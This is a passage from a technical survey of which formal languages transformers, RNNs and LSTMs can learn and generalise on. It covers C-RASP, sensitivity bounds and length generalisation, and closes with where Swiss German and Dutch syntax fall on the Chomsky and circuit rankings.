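Producing an output is a different problem from recognising a language, and results for one do not always carry over to the other. Delétang and colleagues chose output tasks because recognition tasks need negative examples, meaning strings outside the language, and good ones are hard to generate.

Random strings are often too easy to reject. About 88% of unbalanced random strings of 40 round brackets have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can reject these by comparing the two totals, without checking the order of the brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs trained on random Dyck-1 examples failed on strings chosen to mislead them.

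In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks to accept or reject strings from 18 languages. Half of the negative examples were random strings. The researchers made the other half by randomly editing strings in the language, and many of these differed from a correct string by only one or two symbols. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500.

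The best simple RNN was perfect on six of the seven regular languages and on none of the others. The best LSTM was perfect on five regular languages and on MAJORITY. The best transformer was perfect on only two regular languages, one of them again Even Pairs. It was almost perfect on MAJORITY but reached 60% on PARITY. The boundary between regular and non-regular languages therefore still roughly matches what the recurrent networks learned, but not what the transformer learned.

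Several results differ from those of Delétang and colleagues. On Even Pairs, transformers now averaged 99% and simple RNNs 60%, whereas the RNNs had done better on average in the earlier study. In Cycle Navigation, each string lists moves around a circle of five places and ends with a digit for the final place. RNNs and LSTMs had computed that digit perfectly when they had to output it. As recognisers, all three types of network scored 93%, because they accepted some correctly formatted strings with the wrong digit.

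High scores on the harder languages can also be misleading. The simple RNN reached 95% on the language w#w, in which a string appears twice with a marker in between. But a network scores 75% if it accepts every positive example and rejects only the random negatives, which are easy to reject because almost none of them has its only marker in the middle.

The choice of training signal can change a result substantially, even on nearly identical languages. The transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues scored 100% on strings that repeat 10, but those of Butoi and colleagues reached at most 86% on strings that repeat 01. In the first experiment, the network had to predict which symbols could come next, which depends only on the last symbol. In the second, it had to detect a single misplaced symbol anywhere in the string and reject the string at the end.

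A network that perfectly predicts which symbols can legally come next can be used as a recogniser by rejecting a string at its first illegal symbol. But the error is then stored outside the network, while an actual recogniser has to store it internally. Experiments with next-symbol prediction can therefore make a language look easier to recognise than it is.

More detailed training signals do not reliably close this gap. Butoi and colleagues also tried adding next-symbol prediction and language modelling to the recognition task. Each helped in some cases and hurt in others, and training on recognition alone most often worked best.

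### Shortcuts that work only on familiar inputs

Transformers can learn many more automata at a fixed input length than the tests on longer strings suggest. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied networks that output an automaton's state after every symbol. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length.

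Every automaton has a shortcut with about log n layers, the same depth that looped transformers need. If all its groups are solvable, a constant number of layers is enough, because by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem the automaton then decomposes into a fixed number of memory cells and modular counters, each of which a single layer can simulate. If any of its groups is not solvable, the TC0 bound rules out constant depth unless TC0 = NC1.

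Some automata have even shallower shortcuts. One example is a robot that moves left or right along a row of n places and stays put when it hits a wall. A transformer can track the robot with only two layers, for any n, by finding the last time it was at a wall. In a network trained on this task, some attention heads did attend to the times when the robot was at a wall.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on random inputs of 100 symbols for 19 automata. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including the shuffles of five cups. Groups in which order matters needed more layers, as in the word-problem tests on state space models. At this length, a language's complexity affected how many layers the network needed but did not prevent it from learning the language.

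These solutions were less accurate on inputs unlike those in training. In the theoretical shortcut for PARITY, attention counts the ones and the feedforward network looks up whether the count is odd. The lookup has to cover every possible count, so the feedforward network must grow with the input length. It can only learn the counts that occur in the training data, and fewer than one in a thousand random 100-bit strings has more than 65 ones. The trained transformers became less accurate when the share of ones moved away from half, and their errors were mostly on counts that had been rare in training.

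Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings, both for PARITY and for brackets of bounded depth. Shifting the positions at random during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers that wrote out each state and gave more attention to recent tokens. These two changes turned the transformers' shortcut back into a step-by-step computation.

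### Neither ranking is enough for transformers

PARITY and Dyck-1 are a good test of the two rankings. The Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy predicts that PARITY should be easier to learn, but transformers learn Dyck-1 more easily. The circuit classes do not separate the two languages. Known constructions allow a transformer to recognise either one, so expressivity alone does not explain why PARITY is harder to learn.

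A language can even be at the bottom of both rankings and still be hard to learn. One example is the set of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. Recognising it requires remembering the most recent a or b, however many e's follow. An automaton with two states can do this, and so can an AC0 circuit, but Huang and colleagues found that transformers failed to generalise on it.

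This language has no C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues used a version of C-RASP whose programs can also look at nearby positions and test a position modulo a fixed number. They found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages in their retest and proved that the other four have none. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, transformers generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. Whether a program exists also matched the results on eight algorithmic tasks. For example, transformers learned to copy strings in which no symbol occurs twice, but not strings with repetitions. All of these tasks are in TC0, so membership in that class could not have predicted the difference.

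They also proved that an idealised learner generalises on every language that has a C-RASP program. For each n, this learner chooses a transformer close to the simplest that is correct on all strings up to length n/2. A simple transformer here has few layers and heads, low precision, small weights and little attention that depends only on the distance between far-apart positions. If a C-RASP program exists, one fixed bound on complexity is enough for every n, so the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, and once n is large enough for the learner to check all of these strings, its choice is correct on all strings up to length n.

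The theorem does not cover gradient descent, nor does it give the length at which generalisation begins.

### A larger test of C-RASP

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They also trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers stayed almost perfect on the languages with a program, but on the others their accuracy usually collapsed just beyond the training lengths.

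Two very similar languages show what the algorithm detects. Strings in (ab+bbaa)* consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in (ab+aabb)* consist of ab and aabb. Both languages are star-free, so they are regular and in AC0, but only the first has a C-RASP program.

The height, which is the number of a's so far minus the number of b's, is not enough alone to determine the next symbol. Within the block bbaa, the height is −1 after both b and bba, but the next symbol must be b in the first case and a in the second. A second count can distinguish the two cases. This count is the number of falls from 0 to −1 minus the number of rises from −2 to −1, so it is 1 after b and 0 after bba.

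Within aabb, the height is 1 both after a and after aab. The matching count would be the number of rises from 0 to 1 minus the number of falls from 2 to 1. But each block ab adds 1 to this count, so the count grows without limit and no longer separates the two cases, and no other count does either.

The next table compares C-RASP with the two rankings. In both rankings, every class listed includes some languages that transformers learned and some that they did not.

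| Language | Hierarchy | Circuits | C-RASP program? | Transformers generalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab+bbaa)* | Regular | AC0 | Yes | Yes |
| (ab+aabb)* | Regular | AC0 | No | No |
| Last symbol other than e is b | Regular | AC0 | No | No |
| PARITY | Regular | TC0, not AC0 | No | No |
| Dyck-1; MAJORITY | Context-free | TC0, not AC0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror-image strings | Context-free | AC0 | No | No |
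| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Context-sensitive | AC0 | Yes | Yes |
| w#w | Context-sensitive | AC0 | No | No |

C-RASP does not perfectly predict what transformers learn. A C-RASP program can recognise the strings that repeat 01, but the transformers trained by Butoi and colleagues did not learn to do so reliably. Li and Cotterell also found that their transformers learned only languages in a class smaller than C-RASP's. Yang and colleagues gave their networks more help by including the automaton's state after every symbol in the training data.

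Yang and colleagues also chose their network settings partly by accuracy on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of these. This is a reasonable way to test whether training can ever reach a general solution, but it is less informative about how often ordinary training does so.

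### Pretrained language models

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested existing large language models instead of training networks from scratch. Scores fell at each higher level of the hierarchy, with a sharp drop between context-free and context-sensitive tasks. The paper suggests that this drop reflects a fundamental limitation of the models.

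The scores do not show such a limitation. Context-sensitive languages range from aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which small transformers learn, to problems far outside TC0, so a drop at this level may depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. A transformer that writes out enough steps can also solve every problem in P, and many of these are context-sensitive. To separate the effect of the hierarchy from other kinds of difficulty, a benchmark would have to compare tasks that are at different levels but need similar amounts of computation.

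## Why do networks fail to learn what they could express?

A trained network computes only one of the functions its weights could express, and expressivity results do not determine which one. Many functions fit the same training data, and which one the network learns depends on the learner's inductive bias. Transformers are biased against functions whose output depends on many input symbols at once. They also tend to generalise to longer inputs only if the task needs little information about position. Both problems apply to PARITY, because its output depends on every bit and the transformer that Chiang and Cholak built for it by hand needs exact position vectors.

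### How sensitive is a function?

Sensitivity measures how many single-symbol changes to an input change the output. For a function f on strings x of n bits, let x⁽ⁱ⁾ be x with its i-th bit flipped. Then

s(x, f) = the number of positions i for which f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x)

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

The second quantity is the average sensitivity over all strings of length n.

For MAJORITY on four bits, the string 1110 has sensitivity 3, because flipping any of its three 1s removes the majority, while flipping the 0 does not change the output. The same is true of the other three strings with three 1s. Each of the six strings with two 1s, such as 1100, has sensitivity 2, because flipping either 0 creates a majority. The other six strings have sensitivity 0, so the average is (4 · 3 + 6 · 2)/16 = 1.5.

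| Function | Sensitivity on four bits | Average, n = 4 | Average, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4 on every string | 4 | 100 |
| MAJORITY | 3 on four strings, 2 on six, 0 on six | 1.5 | About 8 |
| First symbol | 1 on every string | 1 | 1 |

The average grows in proportion to n for PARITY and to √n for MAJORITY.

### Why sensitive functions need exact weights

Sensitive functions are hard for transformers because attention averages. If a head spreads its attention over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n, but for PARITY that small change has to reverse the answer. The network can magnify small differences with large weights or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which is close to zero when the entries are almost equal, so it greatly magnifies the differences between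 them.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer needs at least one of these two methods. They define the blowup as, roughly, the largest factor by which normalisation magnifies a vector in each layer, multiplied over all layers. If H is the number of heads and C is a number that increases with the size of the weights, then

C · (average of blowup²) ≥ asₙ(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

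The right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n for PARITY, so the weights or the blowup must grow with the input length. It does not grow for MAJORITY or for the task of outputting the first symbol.

A large blowup makes the network sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose some input produces the vector (0.001, −0.001), and flipping one bit turns it into (−0.001, 0.001). Normalisation turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which later layers can easily distinguish. If a slight change in the weights adds 0.01 to the first entry, the vectors become (0.011, −0.001) and (0.009, 0.001). Normalisation then turns both into (1, −1), so the network can no longer detect the flipped bit. On longer inputs the original difference is even smaller, so the weights have to be even more exact.

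Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction. Their theorem covers networks that output +1 or −1 and whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers. As n goes to infinity and then ρ goes to zero, the sharpness is at least the limit of asₙ(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For PARITY, this bound is close to 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. Even a tiny error in the weights therefore makes the network useless on long enough inputs. If the average sensitivity grows more slowly than n, as for MAJORITY, the theorem does not imply any sharpness.

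Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that slightly changing one parameter of their PARITY network greatly increased the loss. According to the theorem, every transformer for PARITY has this problem. The theorem also explains why length generalisation is so difficult for PARITY, since a network that is nearly right at the training lengths will still fail on longer strings. However, the theorem applies only to encoders and to very long inputs, and it describes the loss landscape, not the path that gradient descent takes through it.

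### Sharpness in trained networks

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30 to compute PARITY, MAJORITY, the first symbol and the mean of the bits. They kept only the runs that fitted the function, then measured sharpness, which is how much the output changes when small random noise is added to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the other functions. In 39 successful runs on PARITY at length 25, the loss dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same time.

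A chain of thought removes the difficulty for PARITY if the network writes the parity so far after each bit. Each new token then depends only on the previous token and one input bit, so each step has sensitivity 2 however long the input is. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. Expressivity alone cannot explain this benefit, because a transformer can express PARITY without a chain of thought.

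*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports a more extreme failure. Its four-layer transformers trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit PARITY but reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on those same examples. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so the networks had almost certainly been trained on each one many times and still could not fit them. The paper gives sensitivity as the most likely explanation. But the theorem does not cover inputs this short, and some of Hahn and Rofin's networks did fit PARITY at much greater lengths, so details of the training set-up must matter too.

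Sensitivity does not explain every failure to learn. In the same experiments, transformers could not learn to look up two or three bits at given positions and compute their parity, although this task has low sensitivity. They also could not learn to tell whether a graph contained a given edge until the researchers gave feedback on every edge instead of only on the final answer.

### How rare are the right weights?

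Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how much of the space of possible weights sensitive functions occupy. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the output. MAJORITY on four bits has six of these, while PARITY and the first symbol have none at any length. A transformer with random weights, width D and L layers almost surely has at least

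N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large length N. A random choice of weights therefore has probability zero of computing PARITY, or even the first symbol, at every length with a fixed margin of confidence.

Kövér and colleagues overstate the practical difficulty when they call these functions provably unlearnable. Gradient descent does not choose weights at random, and their own transformers reliably learned the first symbol at moderate lengths. The theorem can also apply only to long inputs. With the width and depth of the language model LLaMA 7B (4,096 and 32), the formula gives about N⁵⁹ strings. This exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N is more than 500, so the theorem cannot apply to shorter inputs.

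### A bias towards simple functions

The preference for low sensitivity also affects how transformers generalise from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin trained them on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used the trained networks to label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with less training data. They then trained new networks on all 1,024 strings, which reached flatter minima for the less sensitive functions than for the originals.

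This experiment built on *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which compared transformers with recurrent networks. Transformers with random weights had a stronger bias towards low sensitivity than recurrent networks did. During training, both transformers and LSTMs learned less sensitive functions first, but transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than LSTMs did.

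The bias towards simple functions can help or hurt. In experiments by Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, transformers generalised almost perfectly on functions of only a few bits even when some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies errors in the input bits instead, and argues that with these errors the bias can stop transformers from learning the true function. Such errors obscure sensitive functions the most. If each bit is wrong with probability 10%, the parity of ten noisy bits matches the true parity only about 55% of the time, so a simpler function may seem to fit about as well.

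Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, describe a similar bias in terms of polynomials. If bits are written as +1 and −1, every function of them is a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Average sensitivity is the average number of bits per product, weighted by the squared coefficients, so a function of low degree also has low sensitivity. Suppose the second bit, x₂, is +1 in every training example. Then x₁x₂ and x₁ fit the data equally well, and a learner biased toward low degree learns x₁. Abbe and colleagues proved that two simpler kinds of network have this bias, but for transformers they only ran experiments, on three functions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that functions of higher degree need larger weights and more sharply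 curved minima.

A preference for low degree cannot fully explain length generalisation. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a learner that always chooses the lowest degree ignores every position beyond the training length. Transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some tasks, so they must have other preferences as well.

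### Which rules carry over to longer inputs?

Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed measuring simplicity by the length of a program. They conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L imitates a transformer's operations and restricts what a program can do with positions. According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have RASP-L programs. They did not generalise on addition, PARITY or copying strings with repeated symbols, for which no RASP-L program is known. Zhou and colleagues did, however, use the conjecture to achieve strong length generalisation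 on PARITY and addition. They also found a case where the conjecture correctly predicts a transformer's behaviour and the preference for low degree does not.

One objection to the conjecture is that RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no program. Another, from *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), is that a short program may not make a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the solution by chance, but a large one with random weights starts out mixing many computations together.

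Huang and colleagues addressed the first objection by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP in their theorem about an idealised learner. The theorem allows a solution to use only periodic information about position, such as whether it is even, and local information, such as which symbol comes immediately before. This is because training on 50 symbols gives a network no information about how position 120 relates to position 3. The learner eventually generalises if one fixed algorithm solves the task at every length with only this information. Every C-RASP program with periodic and local information is such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, the learner's networks must become more and more complex as the inputs get longer.

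This restriction rules out copying long arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues prove that if an input of length 2N is cut in half, the second half uses at most about C log N bits of information about the first, where C depends on the algorithm. This is because attention can select distant positions only by their content and immediate surroundings, which sorts them into a fixed number of groups, and it receives only an aggregate for each group. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits takes N bits of information, which exceeds C log N once N is large enough. If no symbol occurs twice, the network can copy by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing the one after it, but with repeated symbols there may be several matches.

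A string without repeats cannot be longer than its alphabet, so a guarantee for longer and longer strings of this kind requires a growing vocabulary. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, an extension named C*-RASP provides such a guarantee, again for an idealised learner.

### Exceptions to the C-RASP account

Huang and colleagues' own tests on regular languages and algorithmic tasks matched the theory. But they chose their network settings partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 symbols, twice the training length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* used a harder test, training on inputs of up to size 32 and testing up to size 256. It tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, with five runs of each. It counted a task as solved if at least one run scored 90% or more at every size, after correcting for guessing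 on most tasks.

C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, compared with 10 for the star-free languages and 8 each for AC0 and TC0. Sensitivity applied to only six of the tasks and correctly predicted five. Across the theories in the study, predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy.

Two of the three exceptions to C-RASP's predictions were Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with limited nesting depth. Both have C-RASP programs, but no network generalised to size 256. In the third, the network must find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it. Basic C-RASP cannot express this task, but networks with 5 of the 27 combinations generalised. Some versions of the task have C-RASP programs with local information, so this exception may apply only to the basic language.

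A C-RASP program makes generalisation possible but not necessarily likely in any particular run. C-RASP correctly predicts success on Dyck-1 with unlimited depth, for example, but only one of the 135 runs generalised to size 256.

### How long must the training strings be?

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute in general how long the training strings must be to guarantee generalisation, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting. Suppose we know that the target program has at most c symbols. Training on all strings up to length N would identify the target language if any two programs of this size that define different languages disagreed on some string of length at most N. No algorithm can compute such an N for every c.

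The proof encodes equations as languages. For example, this string expresses 2 · 3 = 6:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and the spaces are only for readability. A C-RASP program can check the pattern by comparing counts. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. C-RASP programs can encode any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers, with the program accepting some string exactly when the system has a solution.

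Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it has a solution. If N were computable, an algorithm could decide this by running the program on all strings of length at most N. If the program rejected all of them, it would have to reject every string, so the equations would have no solution. Therefore N is not computable.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary tasks may not need such long strings. For transformers that round every number to fixed precision, Yang and colleagues show that training strings of exponential length are always enough and sometimes necessary. A program that accepts strings with at least 2²⁰ a's is short, because writing that number takes only 21 binary digits. But it rejects every string shorter than about a million symbols, so training strings below that length cannot distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.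 *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reduces the bound to a polynomial by measuring strings by their compressed length, which is small for a long run of a's.

### What an expressivity bound implies about learning

If a language is outside TC0, every transformer to which the TC0 bound applies misclassifies infinitely many strings, regardless of the training method or amount of data. If there were only finitely many errors, TC0 circuits could store the corrections, and the language would be in TC0. But the bound does not determine how long the shortest misclassified string is or how common the errors are.

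Knowing that a language is in TC0 is not enough to conclude that a transformer will learn it. There may be no transformer that recognises the language, and if there is one, training may not find it. The bound also can't be used to predict which of two expressible functions training will find when both fit the data. For example, the general rule for PARITY and a table that looks up the answer from the number of 1s are both expressible. If the table stops at 50, the two agree on all strings of up to 50 bits, but the table fails on a string with 60 1s.

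Experiments cannot easily establish a limit on expressivity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that a network may be large enough for a task and still fail because the loss landscape is too rugged for gradient descent.

An expressivity class can be informative about inductive bias if it describes what simple networks can compute. Membership in TC0 does not show whether a simple network is enough for a task, but C-RASP, a much narrower class, can help show this. When no C-RASP algorithm with periodic and local information solves a task, Huang and colleagues' theorem implies that networks for longer inputs must be more complex. If training favours simple networks, a network trained at one length is then unlikely to work at much greater lengths. Hahn and Rofin's inequality supports a similar argument, because it implies that a sensitive function needs larger weights or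 a larger blowup as inputs get longer.

This reasoning assumes an idealised learner that minimises a measure of complexity. Gradient descent does not explicitly do this, so the evidence that the theory applies to real networks is experimental. Sensitivity and C-RASP also capture different kinds of difficulty. C-RASP correctly predicts that transformers fail on the language in which the last symbol other than e is b. Sensitivity gives no reason to expect this failure, because on average only about two single-symbol changes to a long random string alter the answer.

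*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) attributes transformers' failures on algorithmic tasks to a missing inductive bias, not a lack of capacity. Mohri adds a small linear recurrence to the transformer, and the combined network generalises to longer inputs on tasks where standard transformers fail. But the recurrence also lets the network solve the S5 word problem, so it changes expressivity as well as bias. The results on counting tasks such as PARITY are better evidence for Mohri's explanation, because transformers can express PARITY without the recurrence.

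## Where does human language fall on each ranking?

Human language falls just above the context-free languages on the Chomsky–Schützenberger hierarchy if its clauses can nest and cross without limit. Its place on the circuit ranking is less certain. The grammars that linguists designed to fit its syntax generate only languages in LOGCFL, which is probably larger than TC0. However, the pattern that makes Swiss German non-context-free is in AC0. In real texts, clauses hardly ever nest more than three deep in the way that requires a stack, and small networks can handle that much nesting in a single pass. Working out what a text implies can be harder than checking its grammar.

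### Crossing clauses in Swiss German

Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, proved that no context-free grammar generates exactly the sentences of Swiss German. Linguists had tried to prove this for other languages, but Gerald Gazdar and Geoffrey Pullum had found faults in all the published arguments.

The proof uses subordinate clauses in which the objects come first and their verbs follow in the same order. For example, a speaker can follow "Jan says that" with *mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche*, which means "we let the children help Hans paint the house".

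| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | d'chind (the children, accusative) | em Hans (Hans, dative) | es huus (the house, accusative) |
| Verb | lönd (let) | hälfe (help) | aastriiche (paint) |

Lines drawn from each object to its verb would cross, so linguists call these links cross-serial dependencies. Each verb determines the case of its object. *Hälfe* takes a dative object, and speakers reject the clause if the accusative *de Hans* replaces *em Hans*.

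The proof has four steps:

1. Take all Swiss German sentences that fit one template: *Jan säit das mer*, any number of *d'chind*, any number of *em Hans*, *es huus haend wele*, any number of *laa* (another form of "let"), any number of *hälfe*, and *aastriiche*.
2. The cases must match, so there are as many *laa* as *d'chind* and as many *hälfe* as *em Hans*. If we drop the fixed words and write a, b, c and d for the four repeated ones, the sentences become aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ.
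3. This language is not context-free. In aᵖbᵖcᵖdᵖ, no stretch of p symbols contains both a's and c's, or both b's and d's, so the cut in the pumping lemma always leaves one of the two pairs unequal.
4. If Swiss German were context-free, aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ would be too. A pushdown automaton for Swiss German could check the template as it reads, because the template needs only a finite automaton, and renaming or dropping words does not take a language out of the class.

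The template matters because a simple language can have a complicated part. For example, the set of all strings over a, b and c is regular, but it contains the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The template also makes the proof independent of word order elsewhere in the language. Swiss German allows several other orders in these clauses, but the cases must match in all of them.

Shieber's evidence came from four speakers of the Zurich dialect, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on almost all of them. Shieber admits this was not a controlled experiment. A critic could also say that case is a matter of meaning, so a sentence with the wrong case is odd rather than ungrammatical. Shieber replies that the speakers did not find these sentences odd in meaning, and that no consistent difference in meaning separates verbs that take the dative from verbs that take the accusative.

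The most serious objection is that no one uses arbitrarily long clauses of this kind. The speakers' judgments became less certain beyond three levels of embedding. If there were any fixed limit, even a hundred levels, the pattern would be context-free. Shieber rejects this objection because the same reasoning would imply that every human language is regular, or even finite.

### The right strings and the right structures

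A grammar can generate all the right strings and still assign them the wrong structures. Linguists call the set of strings a grammar generates its weak generative capacity, and the set of structures it assigns to them its strong generative capacity. Shieber's proof concerns only weak generative capacity.

Dutch shows the difference. Kanazawa, in *Multiple Context-Free Languages and Non-Duplicating Macro Languages*, compares how German and Dutch express "that Charles lets Mary help Peter teach John to swim":

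- German: *daß der Karl die Maria dem Peter den Hans schwimmen lehren helfen läßt*
- Dutch: *dat Karel Marie Piet Jan laat helpen leren zwemmen*

The German verbs come in the opposite order to the nouns, so the pairs nest like brackets, while the Dutch verbs come in the same order as the nouns, so the pairs cross. But Dutch nouns do not show case, so the strings amount to roughly nᵏvᵏ, with k nouns followed by k verbs, as Kallmeyer and Bladier point out in *Parsing Beyond CFG* (2018). The rules S → nSv and S → nv generate these strings, but they pair the first noun with the last verb, which would make Karel the one who swims.

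In 1982 Joan Bresnan and colleagues used the structure of such clauses to argue that context-free grammars are inadequate for Dutch. Their argument depends on an analysis of the clauses that other linguists disputed.

Most results on what neural networks can recognise also concern only strings. But for these clauses, matching each noun to its verb is no harder for a circuit than checking the string. In Dutch, a noun with three nouns before it belongs to the verb with three verbs before it, while in German it belongs to the verb with three verbs after it. A TC0 circuit can find either kind of pair by counting the words.

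### Mildly context-sensitive grammars

The context-sensitive languages are a poor model of human syntax because some of them are far harder to recognize than any human language seems to be. In 1985 Aravind Joshi proposed a smaller class, the mildly context-sensitive languages. *Uniform vs. Nonuniform Membership for Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (2016) lists the conditions. The class must contain every context-free language, and each language in the class must be parsable in polynomial time. Each language must also have constant growth, which means that the difference in length between a string and the next longer one never exceeds a fixed limit. This excludes, for example, the language of all strings of a's whose length is a power of 2. Joshi also wanted the grammars to allow only limited kinds of crossing dependencies, a condition that remained informal.

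Joshi's candidate was tree-adjoining grammar, which builds sentences by inserting small trees into larger ones. *Characterizing Structural Descriptions Produced by Various Grammatical Formalisms* (Vijay-Shanker, Weir and Joshi, 1987) introduced a more general type of grammar, the linear context-free rewriting system. Each placeholder in a context-free grammar stands for one string, but in these systems it can stand for several strings that end up in different parts of the sentence.

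Kanazawa gives a grammar for aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ that shows how this works. Its placeholder A stands for a pair of strings (x, y), both empty at first. One rule turns (x, y) into (ax, cy), another turns it into (xb, yd), and a last rule joins the two strings into a sentence. For example, the pair can grow from (b, d) to (ab, cd) and then (aab, ccd), which gives aabccd. Each step adds an object and its verb together, so the grammar also links each object to its verb.

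A grammar's fan-out is the largest number of strings that any of its placeholders stands for. A grammar with fan-out 1 is context-free. Fan-out 2 is enough to keep four blocks of symbols equal in length, as in aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, but six equal blocks need fan-out 3.

The boundary of the mildly context-sensitive class is still in dispute. One test case is MIX, the set of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. In 1991, Joshi and colleagues doubted that a mildly context-sensitive grammar should be able to generate MIX, because it resembles a language with completely free word order. Sylvain Salvati later found a grammar for it with fan-out 2, though its existence is far from obvious. MIX is easy for a circuit or a transformer, since a C-RASP program only has to compare three counts.

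### Which circuits does syntax need?

Moving from context-free to mildly context-sensitive grammars does not raise the upper limit on the circuit ranking. According to Kanazawa, recognising the language of a fixed grammar is LOGCFL-complete for context-free grammars, tree-adjoining grammars and linear context-free rewriting systems. Ordinary parsers, however, take longer on the more powerful grammars. If f is the fan-out and r is the largest number of placeholders that a rule combines, the best known method takes about n to the power f(r + 1) steps. With r = 2, this is n³ for a context-free grammar, which has fan-out 1, and n⁶ for a grammar with fan-out 2. For a sentence of 40 words, that is 64,000 steps versus about 4 billion, ignoring constant factors. Circuits of logarithmic depth can do this in parallel, so a transformer with padding and about log n repetitions of its layers can recognise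 these languages too.

These results assume the grammar is fixed. If the grammar is part of the input, the problem is P-complete for context-free and tree-adjoining grammars and NP-complete for rewriting systems with any fixed fan-out of 2 or more. A speaker has one grammar and applies it to many sentences, so the fixed version is the better model.

Some other linguistic theories allow much harder languages. *Type-logical grammars and formal languages* (2026) proves that type-logical grammars, which treat parsing as finding a proof in a logic, can generate languages whose recognition is NP-complete even when the grammar is fixed. This does not imply that any human language is that hard.

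The same caution applies to LOGCFL, because a human language could be much easier than the hardest language in its class. The Swiss German pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ is in AC0. At each length N, there are only about N/2 possible values of m, and each allows one string. A circuit can check for each string with one AND gate and combine the results with an OR gate. Unlimited nesting needs more than AC0, but the Dyck languages are still in TC0.

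Real sentences are harder than Dyck languages in one respect, because words, unlike brackets, often don't show whether they open or close something. In English, "that" can introduce a clause or point to a noun, and the reader has to work out which. Greibach's hardest context-free language generalizes this kind of choice. Its strings offer several alternatives at each point, and a string belongs to the language if some combination of choices gives correctly nested brackets. It is unclear whether ambiguity in any human language is systematic enough to make recognition this hard. Proving that it is would require facts about arbitrarily long sentences, like those Shieber used for grammatical case.

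### When meaning is harder than syntax

A text can have very simple grammar and still describe something that is hard to follow. Suppose five people sit in a row, and a story consists entirely of sentences like "Anna and Ben swapped seats". A finite automaton with a few states can check the grammar. Deciding whether everyone ends up back in their original seat is the S5 word problem with each permutation written as a series of swaps, so it is NC1-complete.

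Following a single object can be much easier. After "Anna gave the book to Ben", Ben has the book, whatever happened before, so the reader only has to remember the latest handover. Recognising the language of strings whose last symbol other than e is b takes the same kind of memory. Mamba can recognise this language at every length, but transformers failed to generalise on it.

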